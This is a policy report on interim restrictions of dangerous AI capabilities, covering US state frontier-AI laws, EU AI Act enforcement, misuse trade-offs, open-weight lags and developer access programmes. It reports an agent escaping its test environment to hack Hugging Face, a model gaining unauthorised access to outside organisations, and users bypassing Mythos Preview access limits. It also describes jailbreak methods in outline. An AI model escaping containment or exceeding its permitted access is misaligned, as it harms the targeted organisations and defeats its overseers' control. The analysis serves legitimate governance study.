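# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities before comprehensive law: interim measures and public deliberation

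## What is a dangerous AI capability, and what does the law not yet cover?

An AI model can gain a dangerous ability in the months between versions, while a statute governing it takes years. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's legislature passed its law on advanced AI in June 2025, the governor signed a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until such laws take effect, and wherever they leave gaps, developers and governments must decide by other means who may use the most capable models.

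### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined the term by danger, as foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The definition says "could" because developers cannot reliably predict which models will have such capabilities, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety duties to begin before anyone had found one. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only predicts how toxic a compound is, because they thought targeted rules suited those better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply. Legislators have since used a cruder measure, the amount of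 computation used to train the model.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute substantially to severe harm. In biology, the usual example is enabling a person with no expert training to design and synthesise a new biological weapon. In computing, it is finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing code to exploit them at scale. Both abilities are dual use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask a model many of the same questions about a virus, and a security team has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anderljung and colleagues thought automated flaw-finding might eventually favour defenders, provided defenders could find and patch flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. They also cited a chemistry experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic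 molecules it could find. It returned more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

In 2023 the same paper judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous. That judgement now looks dated after two incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, which Constantin recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents arose in the developers' own testing and involved no criminal customer, but a model that can break into a company during a test has the skill such a customer would pay for.

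Developers respond with safeguards, which are technical or organisational barriers to stop users from obtaining harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and check who its customers are. A jailbreak is a way round these barriers, such as a prompt that presents a forbidden request as fiction or splits it into innocent-looking parts. Dual use makes safeguards hard to tune, because a filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some defenders and scientists.

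### Use through a service and possession of the weights

How much control a developer keeps after release depends on what it has released. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. When a developer offers the model as a service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests through a chat page or a programming interface. Because every request passes through the developer's system, the developer can log or refuse requests, tighten a filter after someone publishes a jailbreak, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone.

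An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. The developer can take the files off its website but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or stolen. A government that learns of a danger three months after a model's release can therefore still control a model offered only as a service, but not one whose weights are public.

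### Three state laws that rest on disclosure

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, though several bills are before Congress. Three states have passed laws so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the result a de facto national standard. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

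| Law | Trigger | In effect | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Highest penalty | Official power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None beyond a filing requirement |
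| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None beyond a filing requirement |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

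The state laws mainly require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer defines its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it generally sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. In New York, an office within the state's financial regulator administers the law and can add reporting rules. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company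 and sees unredacted documents. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

These laws address single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed in one of a few listed ways. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts no matter who receives it, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a model step by step against a hospital network therefore appears to fall outside the definition. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, by itself, must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. On the same reading, break-ins like those of summer 2026 would probably not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer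 in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

None of the three laws lets an official block a release or decide who may use a model. If a company's framework commits it to withholding any model above a certain threshold and the company releases one anyway, it has broken the law. The attorney general can then sue for a penalty of at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue for a first violation, but the model stays on the market. The company could also have rewritten the framework before the release, provided it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

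New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the listed contents of the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither law gives the state grounds to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The audit required in Illinois tests whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so a company with a lax framework can pass. On access, the laws require a developer to publish any general restrictions on a model's use, but they don't require it to set any.

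California and New York chose to keep their laws light. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor objected that her state's original bill set "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the rewrite brought it into line with California's law.

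### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act goes further. The European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Most have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet these obligations. For the first year the Commission could only discuss compliance with providers; its power to enforce began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

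*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the escalating powers of the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The office can first demand documents. If they do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, with independent experts and access to the source code. Finally, it can ask a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, the office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

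Although the European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", a provider that does not comply can be fined under Article 101. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider could in principle pay the fine and carry on, but for the largest companies 3% of turnover is billions of euros.

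So far the Commission has used the mildest of its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and more than 30 providers received one (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had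 restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

Even if the Commission used this power fully, gaps would remain. The Act does not require providers to get permission before selling a model, so the Commission generally acts only after a model is on sale, and only for the EU market. It may have no power over testing inside a laboratory. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, which would place the incidents under investigation outside the law. It is also unclear how narrowly the Commission could target a restriction. Cornelißen reads "restrict" as allowing it to keep particular versions or functions out of the EU, but nobody has tested whether it could require a developer to serve only vetted customers. Recalling an open-weight model would stop further distribution but would not affect copies people already have.

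Staffing is the more immediate limit. The EU started enforcement with a team of 38, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. To withdraw a frontier model against its developer's wishes, the EU would need technical evidence that a court would accept, and a team of 38 can build few such cases at once.

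### Development, release and access

An interim measure is a restriction that a developer or government uses until a fuller law is in place. It can apply to development, as when a company puts off training a larger model. It can apply to release, determining whether the developer releases a finished model at all, and whether as a service or as weights. It can also apply to access, determining who may use a released model, which functions they get, and what checks they must pass first.

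Whether a restriction applies to development, release or access determines who can use the ability. A halt to development denies it to everyone, including security teams and vaccine researchers. A block on release leaves it with the developer, whose staff may keep using the model internally. The state laws require regular summaries because of this risk. A limit on access can keep a model available to vetted defenders while shutting out the general public, but someone has to do the vetting.

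Interim measures mostly restrict release and access, because developers and governments tend to discover a dangerous capability by testing a model that already exists, when it is too late to limit that model's training. Restrictions on a service can also take effect very fast. Cornelißen advises German software developers to prepare for the sudden loss of a model, citing the US restrictions that affected two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

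## When is restricting access worth its cost?

When a developer or government restricts a model, most of the people who lose access meant no harm. Whether the restriction is worth that loss depends on how much harm it prevents and how soon would-be attackers can get the same ability elsewhere.

### From capability to harm

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) traces the steps between a person's intention to do harm and the resulting damage. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents such as the laboratory break-ins of summer 2026.

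The Misuse Chain is the sequence of steps in an act of misuse. A person first acquires the means, which include an AI capability and usually things that AI does not supply. A poisoner, for example, needs chemicals and equipment as well as a recipe. The person then carries out the misuse, and the harm reaches its victims through a route such as an email inbox or an unpatched server. Afterwards, the police, the victims and the companies involved respond.

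Other people can interrupt the chain at each step. At the start, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests, or run know-your-customer checks, which verify who customers are and what they intend. Most of these measures require structured access, which means offering a model only as a controlled service. Chemical suppliers can screen orders. Later, software firms can patch flaws and mail providers can block fraudulent messages. After the harm, courts can punish offenders and agencies can change their rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and partly in response, the US government's comment portal added tests to keep bots out.

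Where later measures are good enough, Anderljung and Hazell prefer them, because people who act later know more. A developer who sees a question about breaking into a network cannot easily tell a criminal from the network's own security staff. Once someone has broken in, the difference is usually plain. Their shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, says that restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold:

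- the harm from misuse would be especially large;
- measures at later stages would not contain it by themselves;
- someone can aim the restriction narrowly enough to spare most legitimate use.

Restricting access makes sense for the drug-discovery system that researchers used to design poisons. They produced their list of toxic compounds in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and defending a population against an unknown toxin is very hard. A controlled service could refuse to output compounds above a set toxicity and approve exceptions for scientists who work on antidotes. Restriction is poorly suited to phishing, because a message written to trick an employee looks much like a marketing email, and a filter would block a lot of honest marketing. Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating repeat offenders instead.

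Restrictions on cyber capabilities may not need to last as long as restrictions on biological ones. A patch permanently fixes a software flaw on every machine that installs it, so a restriction on a model that finds flaws may only need to last until the patches are installed. There is no equally quick fix for biological threats, so the case for restricting help with biological weapons does not weaken much after a few months.

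### The misuse-use trade-off

Nearly every restriction stops some legitimate use along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off and express it as the product of two ratios:

> Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
>
> Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

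The value ratio compares all the harm people do with the model to all the good. The targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction separates the two. (One passage in the paper inverts this ratio, but in the formula and the later argument a higher figure is better.) Their product is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost. A product above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the expense of running it or the loss of privacy.

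For example, suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and the average misuse does 500 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.5, so the model does twice as much good as harm, and a total ban would be a mistake. A filter that stops 80% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 16, assuming it affects each blocked request equally. Multiplying the two ratios gives 8, which is a strong case for the filter.

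That case is sensitive to its assumptions, though. The product drops to 0.8 if the estimate of harm is ten times too high, or if nine in ten of the blocked attackers switch to an equally good model. Legitimate users can switch too, which reduces the burden on them, but then the restriction changes little for anybody.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a frontier model. The average harm of a misuse is especially hard to estimate, because a single biological attack could do more harm than thousands of frauds, and estimates of its probability are largely guesswork. The formula is still useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, they may accept the same error rates for a filter and differ only on how likely an attack is.

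Restrictions also have side effects that the immediate users never see. Anderljung and Hazell warn that closing models to academics would leave fewer outsiders able to find the models' faults. But preventing misuse can make a technology more useful. They cite an estimate that internet users would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, in which case far fewer people would use email.

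### The defenders' head start

Both attackers and defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, so it matters who gets it first. If vetted defenders have it some weeks before everyone else, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it to find them. Project Glasswing, the partner programme through which Anthropic controlled access to its Mythos model, is an attempt to give defenders this head start.

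Suppose, for illustration, that the share of systems still exposed halves every 30 days while only defenders have the model. A 60-day restriction then leaves 25% of systems exposed, and a 120-day restriction leaves about 6%. But if a rival releases an equal model to the public on day 30, half of the systems are still exposed at that point, whatever the first developer does. If the first developer still restricts its model until day 120, it withholds the model from legitimate users while criminals can already use an equal one.

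The result depends just as much on how fast defenders work. If exposure halves only every 90 days, the same restrictions protect far fewer systems:

| Days before attackers have an equal model | Still exposed, halving every 30 days | Still exposed, halving every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 79% |
| 60 | 25% | 63% |
| 120 | 6% | 40% |
| 210 | 1% | 20% |

Doubling the speed of repair protects as many systems as doubling the length of the restriction, and it adds no burden for legitimate users. Longer restrictions also bring diminishing returns. At the faster rate of repair, a restriction protects half of all systems in its first 30 days and another 6% in its fourth 30 days, while users who are shut out lose about as much in the fourth month as in the first.

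Real repair is less orderly than a halving curve, partly because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws faster than they can deliver updates may therefore put users at greater risk for a while.

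A shortage of people to repair vulnerabilities is another bottleneck. In October 2026, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including some affecting the software platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off. He took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. He may be right, but the strain also suggests that staffing now limits how fast exposure falls.

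### How soon an equal open-weight model arrives

A head start ends, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as the restricted one. Several groups measure how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

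Other measures of general ability give similar results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

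It is unclear whether the gap between open-source and frontier models is closing. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same testing firm, still showed a three-month gap.

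For a restriction on hacking ability, how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills matters more than how far they trail in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security exercises and on simulated company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from the exercises and the 7-month figure from the networks, where AISI had fewer tests and trusted the comparison less. In the autumn, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for GLM-5.3 at the upper end of that range.

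Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind closed models in cyber than in general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests the reverse. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model four months older in cyber skills and to one six months older in overall ability.

Biology is even harder to judge. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI had found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks.

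### Kimi K3 and its successor

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how misleading a general benchmark can be. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). At the time, the White House was tightening its control over who could use the strongest American models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that K3 matched or beat those models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules, so restrictions would slow only the country that imposed them.

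Security tests, however, showed K3 trailing the best models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, four days before the model's weights. In one test, K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the power to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3's release therefore did not end the head start in hacking ability that restricting access to the best models can provide.

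Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came much closer. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the head start lasted about five months. Nobody has published the real rate at which exposure falls, but in the illustrative calculation, five months would leave 3% of systems exposed if exposure halved every 30 days and 31% if it halved every 90.

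When an equally capable open-weight model does arrive, there are few barriers to using it. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from developing exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied when the testers tried again. Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI spent about $85 on one attempt on a simulated network with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and estimated that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

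Defenders may get somewhat more time than the published lags suggest. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but notes that companies may have had equally capable models earlier. If a developer gives vetted partners access to such a model before its general release, those partners gain the extra weeks.

### Copying by distillation and theft

A rival can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. For this, the rival needs only access to the stronger model's service. Restricting access might therefore slow rivals as well as attackers, in part because rivals would have fewer answers to train on.

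The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain K3's weak results on hacking. This is plausible, because the American models did well with their safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Anyone copying the public versions would collect plenty of good answers about ordinary programming and many refusals about exploits. If this is why K3 did poorly, the effect was short-lived, because K3.1 Pro had largely caught up with Mythos 5 by the autumn.

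If someone stole the weights, any head start over the thief would end immediately. The measurements above would miss this because they cover only published models. A developer that tightly restricts its customers can still lose the head start through poor security, so protecting the weights matters as much as choosing which users to approve.

### Delaying training and withholding a finished model

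In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by six weeks. This is a different kind of restriction, and it probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, simulated the effect of this delay on AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, it postpones them by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

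The figure is so small because the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while research continues. Researchers can spend the six weeks developing better methods that they then use in the run, so the delayed model may be nearly as good as the one they would have had by that date without the delay. Competitors' schedules don't change.

Delays add up when they recur with every model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's simulation and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. They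 explain that the delay would be this short because researchers would keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly behind.

Restricting access to a finished model lets defenders use it while most attackers cannot. In the illustrative case, a six-week restriction cuts exposure to 38%. A training delay keeps the model from defenders too, although it gives them more time with existing tools and may give the developer time for safety work that an estimate of arrival dates does not include. But a government that wants software repaired before criminals get a new hacking tool will achieve more by controlling access to the finished tool than by delaying its training.

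Lifland's own conclusion is more drastic. He thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### Resilience in place of restriction

If restrictions on access last only a few months, governments might do better to focus on surviving misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay which treats AI like earlier technologies, whose effects spread gradually. They regard nonproliferation, the attempt to keep AI capabilities out of most people's hands, as infeasible and probably counterproductive, and make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a resilience programme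 that ranges from protecting democratic institutions to building the technical and policy skills that defence requires.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, calls nonproliferation brittle "because it relies on a single chokepoint". If one developer releases the weights, every other developer's restrictions lose most of their value. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so that one failure does less damage. Stephen Downes lists three further complaints that Kapoor makes about extraordinary intervention: it limits activity because of anticipated but undemonstrated harms, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government processes.

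The measurements of the open-weight lag support the claim that restrictions are brittle. In the case of Mythos 5, a restriction meant to keep a hacking capability out of circulation permanently would have failed within about five months. But a temporary restriction only needs to last until defenders have repaired enough vulnerabilities, and five months may be plenty or far too little for that, depending on how fast they work.

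Kapoor's critics have a stronger point about how many people must act. Restricting access requires cooperation from a handful of developers, while resilience requires hospitals, water utilities and small software firms to spend money on a threat that many of them barely follow. Downes reports that Kapoor treats this as the main objection to his view. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, but they reply that governments that neglect it will be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't help a hospital that is still running unpatched software when the next model comes out.

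Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), rejects the reasoning but keeps much of the policy. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still warns against slowing down defenders while adversaries improve their means of attack. On that view, the danger of AI makes it a mistake to restrict security teams' access and strengthens the case for giving it to them early.

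In cybersecurity the two policies largely support each other. A longer restriction gives defenders more time, and investment in resilience lets them repair more in that time. If it took a year to halve the number of exposed systems, a five-month head start would still leave three quarters of them exposed, and the restriction would have significantly burdened legitimate users for little protection. A government that has restricted a model may also feel less pressure to pay for the repairs.

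In biology, resilience is a weaker substitute for restricting access. Anderljung and Hazell's first measure against toxins, outside the model itself, is to have synthesis companies screen orders and to control the materials an attacker would need. These controls can work even against someone who has the recipe, whichever model supplied it. Until they cover most suppliers, however, restricting the model only postpones the danger, and lifting the restriction after a fixed number of days would make little sense unless the controls had improved by then.

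## What can developers do on their own?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can restrict the model without waiting for a law. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named this practice, in which the developer limits what people can do with the model and stops them from removing the limits by modifying or copying it. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months, looking for misuse before each new release, but it could not take back a version once people had downloaded it. In 2020, it avoided that problem by offering GPT-3 only as a service.

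Developers now use a range of restrictions, from filters that apply to every customer to withholding a model entirely. How strict these restrictions need to be depends largely on how well the filters work.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that recognises forbidden material. It scores a request, an answer or both, and blocks the exchange if the score is too high. This is the mildest restriction, because customers lose only the blocked answers. It stops people who ask openly for harmful help, though a persistent attacker can look for a jailbreak.

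Anthropic has set strict cybersecurity filters on its public models, which "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Customers can still use the models to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. The filters may block requests to prove that a flaw is exploitable, or to attack the customer's own employer's network with permission, because a criminal could send the same requests.

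Even strict filters have not been enough for the most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model with Mythos's hacking skills to everyone. The company therefore had to decide which customers to trust.

### Checks on customers

A know-your-customer check lets a developer learn who is asking and why, which a filter does not. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, applicants choose one of three tiers, and the filters block less at each higher tier. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

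| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, recently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

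An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. A small firm without one can still qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

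These checks keep out anonymous criminals and people with no plausible reason to write exploits. They do less against a dishonest employee of an approved firm, or a state that sets up a front company with genuine documents. Thieves could also steal an approved customer's key, so keys must expire quickly. Customers themselves attest that many of these precautions are in place.

Honest users lose time and privacy. Participants must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Approved users still find some permitted work blocked. The delay can be short for a well-known researcher. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom the filters blocked and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter inferred from early approvals that applicants needed public work tied to a specific organisation,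 such as published research or conference talks, which a capable beginner lacks.

OpenAI opened a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it said it would extend the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams, and offered approved users a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. That month, Anthropic gave its strongest model to about 50 organisations. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, but OpenAI has to vet and monitor more people. OpenAI also has a security consortium, Daybreak, which more closely resembles Anthropic's partner programme.

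Developers have begun to vet users in biology too. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, only to approved organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor in both biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to it as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Vetting is harder in biology than in cybersecurity, where a tester can show written permission from a network's owner. Nobody owns a pathogen in that sense. The nearest equivalent is approval from a laboratory's biosafety committee, which covers the planned experiments but gives little assurance about what a researcher might later do with the model's advice.

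### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Trusted-partner access goes further than customer checks, because only partners chosen by the developer can use the model. Anthropic's Mythos is the main example. The public first heard of it when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts. In the draft, Anthropic warned that such models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

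Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, explained why the company held back the first version, Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted the owners of critical software to fix their flaws first.

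The launch partners were mostly large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation also took part. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of partners made sense because one repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect a great many machines.

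On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

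Bloomberg reported in April that a few people in a private online forum had bypassed the restriction on Mythos Preview and had been using the model since the day it was announced, through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. A partner list doesn't keep out people who can get access through a partner or one of the developer's suppliers, and each added partner makes such access harder to rule out.

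### Flaws found and flaws fixed

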